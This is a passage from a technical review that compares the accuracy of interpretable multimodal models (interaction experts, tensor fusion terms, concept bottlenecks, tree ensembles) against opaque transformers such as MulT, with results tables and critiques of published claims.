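| CMU-MOSI | Sentiment | 23.4 | 23.7 | 0.3 ± 0.9 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Sentiment | 9.2 | 9.4 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
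| YouCook2 | Cooking videos | 12.8 | 12.9 | 0.1 ± 0.3 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs. The scores for sarcasm, humour and sentiment are the percentage of searches that put the right item in the top ten, so they aren't comparable with the accuracy of a sentiment classifier. Sarcasm shows the largest gain. The gains on the two sentiment benchmarks are too small to distinguish from zero, which fits the low estimates of synergy for CMU-MOSEI.

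CHORD was at least as accurate as less structured methods in this test, despite its explicit split into bridge and residual. ConFu, which combines two modalities with a neural fusion network, used the same encoders and scored 1.0 to 3.9 points lower than CHORD on the sarcasm, humour and sentiment datasets. Training CHORD's bridge first and its residual afterwards worked as well as training both together, whereas MRO's sequential variant averaged one point lower than MRO itself.

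## Do separate interaction experts or fusion terms match transformers?

Residual models treat an interaction as whatever the single-modality terms don't predict. Other designs give each kind of interaction its own sub-network, or its own term in a formula, and train them all together. Most of them use the categories of partial information decomposition to show how much a model relies on unique, redundant or synergistic information. Two of these designs, I2MoE and InTense, have been tested alongside MulT. I2MoE matched or beat MulT on nearly every measure, but with about five times as many parameters. InTense was slightly less accurate than MulT.

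### How I2MoE works

I2MoE, the model that Xin and colleagues propose, is a mixture of experts. With two modalities it has four experts, or sub-networks: one for the unique information in each modality, one for redundancy and one for synergy. With n modalities it has n + 2. Each expert is a complete fusion model that receives every modality, and in the main experiments each expert is a MulT. A small extra network reads the encoded inputs and gives every expert i a weight wᵢ. The prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' predictions:

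ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ

The experts have identical designs and differ only through training. For each training example, an expert runs once on the complete input and once more for each modality, with random numbers in place of that modality's vector. An interaction loss then compares the outputs. The text expert's output should change when the text vector is random and stay the same when any other vector is. The synergy expert's output should change whichever vector is random, and the redundancy expert's output should never change. Training adds this loss to the usual prediction loss. After training, each expert runs only on the complete input.

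For the sarcastic review, a well-trained model might produce these ratings on the scale from −3 to +3:

| Expert | Complete input | Random voice | Random text | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to text | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
| Unique to voice | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Redundancy | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Synergy | −3 | +1 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.80 |
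| Total | | | | 1.00 | −1.60 |

The model rates the review as negative because of synergy, as the last column shows. People who saw the expert weights for 20 films mostly found them reasonable, but the architecture does not prevent the "text" expert from using the voice.

### I2MoE and InterpretCC against MulT

Xin and colleagues gave MulT and I2MoE the same encoders and prediction layers, and averaged three runs with different random seeds. They used the datasets ADNI, CMU-MOSI, MIMIC-IV, IMDB and ENRICO. On MIMIC-IV, the models predict death within a year from laboratory values, notes and diagnosis codes. IMDB has 25,959 films, each with a poster and a plot description, which models label with any of 23 genres. ENRICO has 1,460 Android app screens in 20 design categories, each shown as a screenshot and a wireframe (a schematic outline).

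The table also includes InterpretCC, another mixture of experts designed for interpretability. G is each model's accuracy gap to MulT.

| Test | MulT | I2MoE | G | InterpretCC | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, accuracy | 59.57 ± 0.66 | 65.08 ± 1.52 | −5.51 | 54.53 ± 3.43 | 5.04 |
| ADNI, AUROC | 77.21 ± 0.51 | 81.09 ± 0.02 | −3.88 | 72.18 ± 1.70 | 5.03 |
| MIMIC-IV, accuracy | 72.42 ± 2.53 | 69.78 ± 0.91 | 2.64 | 72.34 ± 4.48 | 0.08 |
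| MIMIC-IV, AUROC | 68.79 ± 3.34 | 68.81 ± 0.99 | −0.02 | 61.93 ± 2.53 | 6.86 |
| IMDB, micro F1 | 59.68 ± 0.19 | 61.00 ± 0.44 | −1.32 | 58.00 ± 0.23 | 1.68 |
| IMDB, macro F1 | 51.41 ± 0.04 | 52.38 ± 0.48 | −0.97 | 48.68 ± 0.11 | 2.73 |
| CMU-MOSI, accuracy | 68.80 ± 0.78 | 71.91 ± 2.20 | −3.11 | 75.85 ± 0.07 | −7.05 |
| ENRICO, accuracy | 47.37 ± 1.82 | 48.22 ± 1.61 | −0.85 | 47.60 ± 1.56 | −0.23 |

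I2MoE beat MulT on six of the eight measures, tied on one and lost on one. Its largest gains were 5.5 points of accuracy on ADNI and 3.1 on CMU-MOSI, where MulT's score was unusually low. The gain on ENRICO amounts to about two more of the 219 test screens classified correctly.

The one loss was 2.6 points of accuracy on MIMIC-IV. SwitchGate and MoE++ are opaque variants of MulT with sparse expert layers, in which only some sub-networks process each input. They reached accuracies of 71.0% and 72.5% on MIMIC-IV, against 69.8% for I2MoE, and SwitchGate was also slightly ahead on CMU-MOSI. These results, from Xin and colleagues' table, contradict their statement that I2MoE outperformed both models on all the datasets.

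Accuracy on MIMIC-IV also fell when Xin and colleagues built the experts from other fusion models. Compared with the same fusion model on its own, it fell by 0.56 points with SwitchGate, 2.49 with InterpretCC and 11.82 with MoE++. AUROC rose by 0.82, 4.43 and 0.65 points, respectively. On the other four datasets, none of these versions scored lower than the fusion model alone.

Xin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to class imbalance. They say the new model predicts the more common outcome less often, which lowers accuracy but can improve its ranking of patients. This is plausible because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off above which the model predicts death. A hospital could probably recover some of the accuracy by moving the cut-off. But without that adjustment, the MoE++ version makes 39 mistakes per hundred patients instead of 27, and its AUROC gain is too small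 to distinguish from chance.

The accuracy gap can depend heavily on the dataset and the baseline. InterpretCC trailed MulT by about 5 points on ADNI but led it by about 7 on CMU-MOSI. However, low-rank multimodal fusion, an older opaque method, scored 76.63% on CMU-MOSI, which was 0.8 points above InterpretCC and 4.7 points above I2MoE.

### Why I2MoE's gain is not a gain from transparency

Across the five datasets, I2MoE had 4.1 to 6.2 times as many parameters as the MulT it beat. On CMU-MOSI, for example, I2MoE had 673,935 and MulT had 134,402. Extra parameters let a model fit more patterns, and averaging several networks that make different mistakes often improves accuracy even if none of them is interpretable. Xin and colleagues did not test a MulT as large as I2MoE.

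One of their ablations comes close to such a test. It keeps all the experts and the network that weights them but removes the interaction losses, so nothing encourages the experts to specialise. This version reached 58.7% accuracy on ADNI, 69.5% on CMU-MOSI and 47.6% on ENRICO, each within a point of plain MulT. The extra parameters alone seem to have improved accuracy very little, and most of the gain on ADNI must have come from the interaction losses.

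The interaction losses may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to transparency. Replacing a modality with noise during training is a form of regularisation, which an opaque model could also use. On ADNI, the best single expert, a MulT of roughly ordinary size, reached about 63%, more than 3 points above plain MulT.

The ADNI result is also fragile. Xin and colleagues tested five ablations and two other ways of masking a modality (with zeros or with an average vector), and all seven versions scored between 56.8% and 59.9%, close to MulT's 59.6%. It is hard to see why masking with an average vector instead of a random one should lower accuracy by 5 points. Perhaps they tuned the settings for the final version and reused them for the others.

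On CMU-MOSI, the interaction losses had a weight of 0.005 in training, a hundredth of their weight on ADNI. Removing them still lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but the full model's standard deviation over three runs was 2.2 points, so the drop may be mostly due to chance.

### InTense: a separate term for each product

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, present InTense, which uses a single sum in place of experts. It encodes each modality as a vector, then creates a further vector for a pair by multiplying every number in one modality's vector by every number in the other's. The score is

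score = b + Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ

where i runs over the modalities and their products, fᵢ is a normalised vector, wᵢ holds its learned weights and b is a constant. In the version that Varshneya and colleagues tested, the relevance of each term is the length of its weight vector as a share of the total:

relevanceᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ / Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖

If the lengths were 3 for text, 1 for voice and 4 for their product, the relevance scores would be 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. These scores describe the whole dataset because the weights are the same for every clip.

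The lengths would be misleading without the normalisation. If one number in the voice vector is always 1, the product of text and voice contains a copy of the text vector, so an effect of the words alone can look like an interaction. The training penalty makes this more likely because it applies to the total length of the weight vectors. Separate weights of 3 on text and 4 on voice have a total length of 7, but together in the product's vector they have a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

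InTense prevents this by shifting every vector to an average of zero before multiplying, which removes any useful constant. Three modalities need further corrections because the product of two varying signals can also be constant. For example, if voice and face are both +1 or both −1 in every clip, their product is always 1.

Varshneya and colleagues tested InTense on artificial data in which the label was the XOR of two modalities and a third was irrelevant. InTense gave a high relevance score only to the product of the first two, whereas Multimodal Routing's average coefficients were highest for the combination of all three.

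They also compared accuracy on four real datasets, with ten runs per model. MNL is InTense without the products, so it is purely additive.

| Dataset | MulT | InTense | MNL | Multimodal Routing | MRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, sentiment | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| CMU-MOSI, sentiment | 82.7 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 75.8 |
| UR-FUNNY, humour | 66.2 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
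| MUStARD, sarcasm | 71.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 65.9 | 66.5 |

InTense trailed MulT by 0.6 to 3.0 points, or 1.6 on average. Varshneya and colleagues' claim that their models are within 2% of MulT holds only for the better of their two models on each dataset. InTense beat the other two opaque models they tested, a simple concatenation of the encoded inputs and an older tensor network, by at least 2 points on every dataset.

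The additive model trailed MulT by 1.6 points on CMU-MOSEI, 1.9 on CMU-MOSI, 2.8 for humour and 3.8 for sarcasm. This order makes sense because interactions should matter most for sarcasm. Adding products recovered 1.0 point on CMU-MOSEI, 1.7 for humour and 2.2 for sarcasm, but lowered accuracy on CMU-MOSI by 1.1. The best settings for each dataset include only one product of two modalities, so a fairly simple sum came close to MulT. On sarcasm, a text-only model scored 68.6%, higher than the additive model with all three modalities.

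These results also include a direct comparison of MRO with MulT, which Wörtwein and colleagues did not make. MRO was 2.4 to 6.9 points less accurate than MulT in this experiment, so it did not come as close to MulT as it had to a small perceptron network. The encoders may explain part of that gap, since MRO and InTense used recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, while MulT used its own transformer layers. However, switching InTense to transformer encoders made little difference, and it still trailed MulT by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

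### Weights computed from information

Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, apply the information categories more literally. Their model, PIDReg, predicts a number, such as a sentiment rating or a person's age. Two encoders produce the vectors Z₁ and Z₂, and the model fuses them as

Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + w₃(Z₁ ⊙ Z₂)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training does not learn these three weights directly. Instead, the model estimates the unique information in each vector (U₁ and U₂), the redundancy R and the synergy S, and sets

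w₁ = (U₁ + ξR) / T,  w₂ = (U₂ + (1 − ξ)R) / T,  w₃ = S / T

T is the sum of the four estimates. During training, ξ is randomly set to 0 or 1, so the information the modalities share is not always credited to the same one. Exact estimates are infeasible for long vectors in general, but manageable if the vectors and the target are jointly Gaussian, so extra losses push the encoders towards such a distribution. The weights stay fixed once the estimates settle.

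For face and text on CMU-MOSEI, the estimates were 0.023 for information unique to the face, 0.030 for information unique to the text, 0.318 for redundancy and 0.690 for synergy. With the redundancy split evenly, the weights are 0.17 for the face, 0.18 for the text and 0.65 for their product. These weights describe only what enters a three-layer network that turns Z into the prediction, so they don't show how much each part contributes to the score. They are also the same for every clip.

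Some of the estimates are also implausible. For sound and text on CMU-MOSI, the four add up to about 9.8 nats, which would mean almost perfect prediction under the Gaussian assumption, but the correlation between predicted and correct ratings was 0.66, equivalent to about 0.3 nats. This is probably because the model computes the estimates from batches of 32 clips with 128 features each, so chance patterns can fit the ratings exactly.

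PIDReg's predictions were nevertheless competitive when Ma and Yu tested it on six datasets against four or five other methods. When predicting age from two kinds of brain scan, it was off by 6.3 years on average, against about 6.8 for the next-best method. With face and text, its lead in two-class accuracy was only 0.3 points on CMU-MOSI and 0.4 on CMU-MOSEI. With sound and face but no text, it fell behind one other method on both datasets.

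The models compared with PIDReg did not include MulT. A three-modality version of PIDReg scored 81.7% on two-class CMU-MOSEI sentiment and 48.7% on seven-class sentiment. MulT's scores in the Multimodal Routing paper are 0.8 and 3.1 percentage points higher, but they come from a different experiment.

Ma and Yu replaced the product Z₁ ⊙ Z₂ with a cross-attention block and kept the rest of the model. Two-class accuracy on CMU-MOSEI fell from 80.6% to 69.7%, but the mean absolute error of the ratings barely changed, from 0.642 to 0.645. Another variant had a lower error than the product, 0.636, but a two-class accuracy of only 67.3%. Models with such similar errors should not differ this much in how well they separate positive from negative clips, so something other than fusion probably affected the two-class scores. Judged by mean absolute error, the product and cross-attention performed about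 equally well.

### CERD and incomplete medical records

CERD, the model for brain disorders by Wan and colleagues, adds up its separate predictions and, for any missing modality, generates a substitute vector from the patient's other data. The weight of each prediction b is proportional to

q_b × κ_b × exp(β_b)

Here β_b is a learned number, and q_b measures reliability, with q_b equal to 1 if all the inputs are real measurements and lower if some are substitutes. The confidence κ_b is 1 − H/log C, where C is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. With three possible diagnoses, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.42, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give only 0.01. An undecided prediction therefore has almost no influence, but a confident one can have a lot even if it is wrong.

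CERD reports one contribution per modality by dividing each prediction's share equally among the modalities it uses. So the prediction from all four modalities counts equally towards each of them, even if it depended almost entirely on the brain scan.

Wan and colleagues compared CERD with six other models on ADNI and the ADHD dataset. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of three runs for the strongest of those models. AnyMod is an opaque model that accepts any combination of inputs.

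| Model | ADNI, accuracy | ADNI, AUROC | ADHD, accuracy | ADHD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERD | 65.7 ± 1.1 | 81.1 ± 0.6 | 63.2 ± 2.3 | 74.5 ± 0.8 |
| I2MoE | 64.1 ± 2.3 | 79.4 ± 1.6 | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 71.6 ± 1.6 |
| AnyMod | 64.8 ± 4.6 | 79.8 ± 2.1 | 59.1 ± 1.6 | 70.4 ± 2.0 |
| MoE++ | 59.8 ± 0.5 | 79.2 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 1.6 | 70.0 ± 2.6 |
| Flex-MoE | 62.3 ± 1.1 | 77.8 ± 1.0 | 59.7 ± 1.7 | 72.9 ± 1.0 |

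CERD had the highest mean on every measure, but it beat the best opaque model's accuracy by only 0.9 points on ADNI and 0.4 on the ADHD data, both well within the spread between runs. The comparison did not include MulT. It also provides an independent test of I2MoE, which beat MoE++ by 4.3 points of accuracy on ADNI but lost to it by 3.0 on the ADHD data.

Much of CERD's advantage may come from how it handles missing data. When Wan and colleagues tested only ADNI participants with complete records, CERD's lead in macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across diagnoses) was 0.6 points. When they removed one modality from each record, the lead grew to 5.9 points.

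The ablation that removes the separate predictions is therefore better evidence about transparency than the ranking, because both versions fill in missing data the same way. Besides losing accuracy, the version without separate predictions lost 1.4 points of AUROC and 2.2 points of macro F1 on ADNI, and 1.2 and 1.3 points on the ADHD data. Most of these differences are not much larger than the spread between runs, but the version with separate predictions did better in every case.

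## How much is lost when a model must use concepts, trees or formulas?

An interaction expert can show that words and voice together lowered the score of the sarcastic review, but the vectors it combines are still lists of unnamed numbers. Concept bottlenecks, trees and symbolic formulas are meant to make those numbers readable too. They lose almost no accuracy on some tasks and more than 20 points on others, and much of the loss depends on whether the readable vocabulary suits the task.

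### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A detector g scores every concept on a list that people can read, such as "word of praise" or "flat voice". A classifier h then predicts the label from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x₁, …, xₙ),  ŷ = h(ĉ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the modalities and ĉ is the vector of concept scores. The classifier is usually linear, so the score for label k is a weighted sum, Σⱼ wₖⱼĉⱼ. Each term is one concept's contribution. A linear classifier can't represent XOR, so it may need an extra concept for a combination, such as "voice contradicts words".

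*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways to train a concept bottleneck model. Joint training reduces the errors on concepts and labels together. Independent training trains the concept detector on concept labels and the classifier on correct concept values. Joint training usually gives more accurate predictions, partly because the concept scores can carry information about the label that the concepts' names don't express, a problem known as leakage.

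### What a missing concept costs

Two clips with identical concept values must receive the same prediction. If every concept is a plain yes or no, the highest possible accuracy is therefore

A\* = Σ_c P(c) × max_y P(y | c)

where c runs over the combinations of concept values and y over the labels. For each combination, the best classifier picks the most common label and gets the rest wrong.

Suppose 100 of 200 reviews contain words of praise and the other 100 are plainly negative. Of the praising reviews, 70 are sincere and 30 are sarcastic. If "word of praise" is the only concept, the best classifier labels all 100 praising reviews positive and gets 170 of the 200 right, or 85%. If a second concept, "flat voice", is present in 27 of the sarcastic reviews and 7 of the sincere ones, the classifier can label praising reviews with a flat voice negative and get 27 + 63 + 100 = 190 right, or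 95%.

Real concept lists can be very incomplete. CUB, the standard test for concept bottlenecks, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with attributes such as "curved beak". In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each photograph's annotations alone. The best correctly identified 37.5% of birds, whereas published bottleneck models often exceed 70%.

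This is only a rough ceiling, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, and an image model can measure how curved a beak is while the annotation records only whether it is curved. Still, such a large difference suggests that much of the published accuracy comes from information outside the annotated concepts.

### Bottlenecks for text and images together

Moreau and colleagues' model, f-CBM, is one of the few concept bottlenecks that take two modalities as input. It builds on CLIP, a pretrained pair of encoders that give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The model joins the image and text vectors and computes the concept scores from them. Instead of weighting each score, it passes the score through a learned curve and adds up the results:

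scoreₖ = sₖ Σⱼ φⱼₖ(ĉⱼ)

Each curve φⱼₖ shows how concept j affects label k, and sₖ is a learned scale. For sports articles, the curve for "athletic performance" rises and then levels off. The model is additive in its concepts, though its text and image encoders remain opaque.

The comparison model is CLIP fine-tuned on the same data without a bottleneck. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and G is the accuracy gap.

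| Dataset | CLIP-base | f-CBM | G | CLIP-large | f-CBM | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 90.6 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 90.7 | 0.8 |
| DBpedia (text) | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 0.4 |
| N24News (text and image) | 98.5 | 97.7 | 0.8 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 0.3 |
| CUB (text and image) | 91.3 | 79.3 | 12.0 | 95.8 | 85.3 | 10.5 |

The accuracy gap is under one percentage point on three datasets but at least 10 points on CUB. The three datasets with small gaps involve easy tasks. For N24News, Moreau and colleagues kept only four of the 24 news sections (sports, music, food and technology) and had a language model propose 195 concepts for distinguishing them. Almost any relevant vocabulary should separate food from sport. Even so, the 0.8-point gap with CLIP-base means about 50% more errors, 2.3 per hundred instead of 1.5.

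CUB was the harder test, even though the researchers reduced it to 15 species and used 112 attributes. It has no captions, so they generated descriptions from each photograph's annotated attributes. Because the text given to the model already described many of the concepts, a shortage of concepts may not be the main reason for the gap. The detector learned to reproduce similarity scores from another version of CLIP instead of the annotations, which could have blurred differences between species.

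Accuracy also depended heavily on the bottleneck's design. On CUB, three other bottlenecks, all with linear classifiers, trailed CLIP-base by 21.1 to 25.1 points, about twice f-CBM's gap. The curves may explain f-CBM's advantage, but Moreau and colleagues tested their effect only on N24News, where replacing them with a linear layer hardly changed the accuracy.

Independent training had the largest gap on every dataset, including 4.0 points on AG News and 25.1 on CUB with CLIP-base. Its CLIP-base results for DBpedia and N24News are identical on all four reported measures, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

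Results from these models don't show how much accuracy would be lost by replacing a network like MulT, because CLIP encodes text and images separately and the unrestricted version combines them only near the end. Each concept's score also adds together the evidence from both modalities, so a high score for "athletic performance" doesn't show whether the evidence came from the article or the photograph.

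### The vocabulary has to fit the task

Most vision-language concept bottlenecks classify images alone and use language only to name the concepts or labels. We therefore can't use them to measure how much accuracy is lost by combining modalities in a readable way, but they provide well-controlled comparisons of the same image encoder with and without concepts.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores an image and each possible label on the same list of concepts. To get a label's overall score, the model multiplies the image's score by the label's score for each concept, adds the products and scales the sum. An image that scores high on "striped fur" therefore matches labels that also score high on it.

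They tested two versions on frozen CLIP encoders. The adapted version learned from each dataset's training images and used concepts that a language model wrote for the dataset's classes. They compared it with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on the encoder's output. The zero-shot version used 15,000 general concepts without training on the target dataset, and they compared it with ordinary zero-shot CLIP.

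| Dataset | Linear probe | Adapted bottleneck | G | Zero-shot CLIP | Zero-shot bottleneck | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 98.0 | 97.5 | 0.5 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 87.5 | 84.1 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 83.9 | 81.9 | 2.0 | 75.3 | 66.1 | 9.2 |
| Food-101 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 1.8 | 92.9 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 95.1 | 91.2 | 3.9 | 93.5 | 76.6 | 16.9 |
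| DTD (textures) | 82.1 | 75.6 | 6.5 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 5.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 84.5 | 75.0 | 9.5 | 62.3 | 36.3 | 26.0 |
| Average | | | 3.9 | | | 9.8 |

The gap is smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, and largest on CUB, whose bird species may differ only in small details. Accuracy on CUB was 26 points lower even with a vocabulary of 15,000 concepts. Shi and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may lack the attributes that distinguish one bird from another. The next-largest zero-shot gap is on Oxford Pets, where the task is to recognise breeds.

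Using concepts also made it harder to match images with captions. Given a caption, the bottleneck ranked the right image first 3.1 percentage points less often than CLIP on Flickr30k and 3.7 points less often on MSCOCO, two collections of captioned photographs. Given an image, it ranked the right caption first 13.6 and 14.4 points less often. The paper's claim that the retrieval gap stays under 5% therefore holds only for finding images.

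Some of the loss may occur because the model fails to detect concepts on its list. When Shi and colleagues raised the scores of concepts that an object detector had marked as present in each image, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. But the detector apparently checked only for concepts associated with the image's correct class, so the correction may have partly revealed that class.

### Better encoders, better concept scores

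*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measures how the accuracy gap changes with the image encoder. It combines four image encoders with four vision-language models on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The vision-language models supply the scores that the concept detector learns to reproduce.

| Image encoder | Linear probe | Best bottleneck | Worst bottleneck | Range of G |
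|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.3 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 89.3 | 0.5 to 3.4 |
| Franca | 94.1 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 0.4 to 5.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 0.4 to 3.0 |

Better encoders generally made the bottleneck more accurate and often reduced the gap, though not for every pairing. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the image encoder matters more than the vision-language model. That holds for accuracy but not for the gap, which moved from 1.2 to 5.7 points with ResNet when only the source of the concept scores changed.

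The gap also depended on the task. With ResNet and one fixed source of concept scores, it was 5.8 points on ImageNet100 but 11.9 on Places365, whose 365 kinds of scene are much harder to tell apart. Both figures come from a bottleneck trained to imitate the linear probe's predictions. Without this imitation, the gaps were 9.0 and 13.7 points.

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step in the concept detector for a reason that affects how to read other results. If the detector and the classifier are both linear, with weight matrices W_C and W_F, then

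W_F W_C φ(x) = Wφ(x)

where φ(x) is the encoder's output and W is a single matrix. With enough concepts, the model can behave like a linear probe whatever the concepts are called. In their experiments, linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% on ImageNet100 even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. The non-linear version lost roughly 25 points with irrelevant concepts.

This makes some small gaps hard to interpret. *V2C-CBM* (2025) lists results for LaBo, an earlier bottleneck with a linear classifier, on ten image datasets. LaBo trailed a linear probe on the same encoder by 1.7 points on average and led by 0.1 points on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues tested LaBo with a smaller encoder and let only about five concepts count towards each class. Its average accuracy on four datasets was 47.4%, against 71.1% for their own model. LaBo's accuracy evidently depends on using many concepts, which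 also makes each prediction harder to read.

A short list of concepts can work if an algorithm chooses it for the task. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a frozen encoder. This autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features from a much larger set. The method repeatedly adds the feature that best accounts for the difference between the bottleneck and an opaque classifier on the same encoder. On six image and two text datasets, the resulting bottleneck stayed close to the opaque classifier with about a tenth as many concepts as comparable methods. But the features are named only after selection, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check them.

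The accuracy gap also varies widely between bottlenecks on the same task. In one comparison in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), a linear probe scored 73.8% and thirteen bottlenecks scored from 57.3% to 76.5%. The best bottleneck had an advantage over the probe because it also retrained the last stage of the encoder. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns against comparing accuracies across papers because encoders, concept lists and access to image features all differ.

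### Concepts for each modality in video

Concept labels can also improve a transparent model that doesn't use them in its calculation. *Leveraging multimodal explanatory annotations for video interpretation with Modality Specific Dataset* (2025) uses 5,783 clips from 20 films. Experts marked whether each clip objectifies a character and which of eleven visual, textual and sound concepts explain that judgement.

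The transparent design has a separate network for each of the three modalities and takes the highest of their probabilities, so a person can see which modality triggered a positive prediction. The more opaque design has one transformer for vision and text and another for vision and sound, and takes the higher of their probabilities.

Ordinary training teaches every network the clip's overall label, so a text network may learn to call a clip objectifying when only the camera work is. The concept labels avoid this by marking whether each network's own modality contains a reason for the label. With ordinary training, the separate networks scored 7.25% below the joint ones on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare labels. With concept-based training, the difference fell to 3.30%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

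The task suits separate networks because a clip counts as positive if at least one modality contains an objectifying concept. The correct rule is therefore an "or" over three judgements, which the maximum can represent well. The concepts guide only training, and a prediction doesn't list the concepts behind it.

### Tree ensembles on clustered tokens

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests that a person can follow. *Interpretable Multimodal Classification with Linear Discriminant Tree Ensembles* (Moattari, 2026) adapted trees to text, sound and facial movements and compared them with MulT.

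The method groups similar words, similar sounds and similar facial expressions into clusters. It then counts how many tokens in each clip belong to each cluster, for example four from a cluster of praising words and five from a cluster of flat-voice sounds. Some versions also count pairs of clusters whose tokens appear next to each other, which preserves a little of the tokens' order.

An ordinary tree tests one count at a time. Moattari's trees test a weighted combination, which they get from linear discriminant analysis. With two classes, the weights w and constant b are

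w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),  b = −½(μ₁ + μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average counts for positive and negative clips and Σ describes how the counts vary together. A clip goes to one branch if w · x + b is above zero and to the other if it is not.

Suppose happy clips at some node average three praise tokens and one flat-voice token, while other clips average one praise token and three flat-voice tokens. If the two counts vary independently, each with a variance of one, then w = (2, −2) and b = 0. The node therefore sends a clip to the "happy" branch when it has more praise tokens than flat-voice tokens. A clip with four praise tokens and five flat-voice tokens scores 2 × 4 − 2 × 5 = −2 and goes to the "other" branch. An ordinary tree would need several tests to approximate this rule.

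A linear discriminant forest trains many such trees on random samples of the clips and combines their votes. One tree ten levels deep can contain more than a thousand tests, so nobody could follow the forest by hand. People instead read an importance score for each cluster. According to Moattari, the more accurate ensembles tended to have less interpretable scores.

### The trees against MulT

The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs on IEMOCAP. LMF-MulT is a variant of MulT, and F1-mod is Moattari's modification of F1.

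| Model | Accuracy, happy | Accuracy, sad | F1, happy | F1, sad | F1-mod, happy | F1-mod, sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 86.5 ± 1.1 | 82.0 ± 4.3 | 84.8 ± 6.6 | 82.0 ± 8.4 | 46.0 ± 6.7 | 66.6 ± 6.5 |
| LMF-MulT | 86.4 ± 1.0 | 84.9 ± 4.8 | 84.8 ± 7.1 | 84.6 ± 9.9 | 46.7 ± 5.2 | 69.5 ± 1.4 |
| Ordinary random forest | 86.7 ± 1.2 | 81.0 ± 2.0 | 82.7 ± 5.7 | 79.2 ± 6.4 | 60.3 ± 8.6 | 68.0 ± 3.7 |
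| Linear discriminant tree | 86.9 ± 1.4 | 82.4 ± 3.8 | 83.0 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 7.7 | 63.2 ± 9.6 | 50.8 ± 12.0 |
| Linear discriminant forest | 86.3 ± 0.8 | 81.4 ± 3.1 | 83.5 ± 5.0 | 80.8 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 9.4 | 69.5 ± 1.3 |

On standard F1, the linear discriminant forest trailed MulT by 1.3 points for "happy" and 1.2 for "sad", and no other tree ensemble scored higher on either emotion. Both differences are well within chance, since the standard error of the 1.3-point difference is about 2.6 points if the runs are independent. The forest came close to MulT, but the experiment is too noisy to rule out a gap of several points in either direction.

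Accuracy for "happy" is even less informative. This study's rerun of Multimodal Routing scored 85.6%, with an F1 of 79.0. A model that always answered "not happy" would get exactly those scores if 85.6% of clips were not labeled "happy". If so, MulT and the trees beat that constant answer by only about a point.

On CMU-MOSI, the two transformers had F1 scores of 76.4 ± 9.1 and 73.7 ± 5.3. The best tree ensemble, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting), scored 72.1 ± 4.8. The larger gap is 4.3 points, but again the runs varied widely. Both transformers beat XGBoost in one of the table's two accuracy columns, but XGBoost beats both by at least 5.9 points in the other. Moattari does not explain the difference.

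Weighted combinations may not be essential to these results. The ordinary random forest had an average F1 of 81.0 across "happy" and "sad", compared with 82.2 for the linear discriminant forest. Replacing discriminant analysis with principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, gave 82.8. Clustering mattered much more, since the forest's F1 fell to 58.9 without it.

Moattari also reports an F-measure of 84.2% for the forest on a new dataset of mathematics questions and describes this as close to that of multimodal transformers. But the table for that dataset includes no transformer, and the same forest scored only 48.3% under two of the four label definitions.

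### Where the 4.3% gain comes from

Moattari's abstract reports a gain of 4.3% over MulT, but on F1-mod. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the two measures are

F1 = TP / (TP + FP/2 + FN/2)

F1-mod = TP / (TP + FP/(2m) + FN/2)

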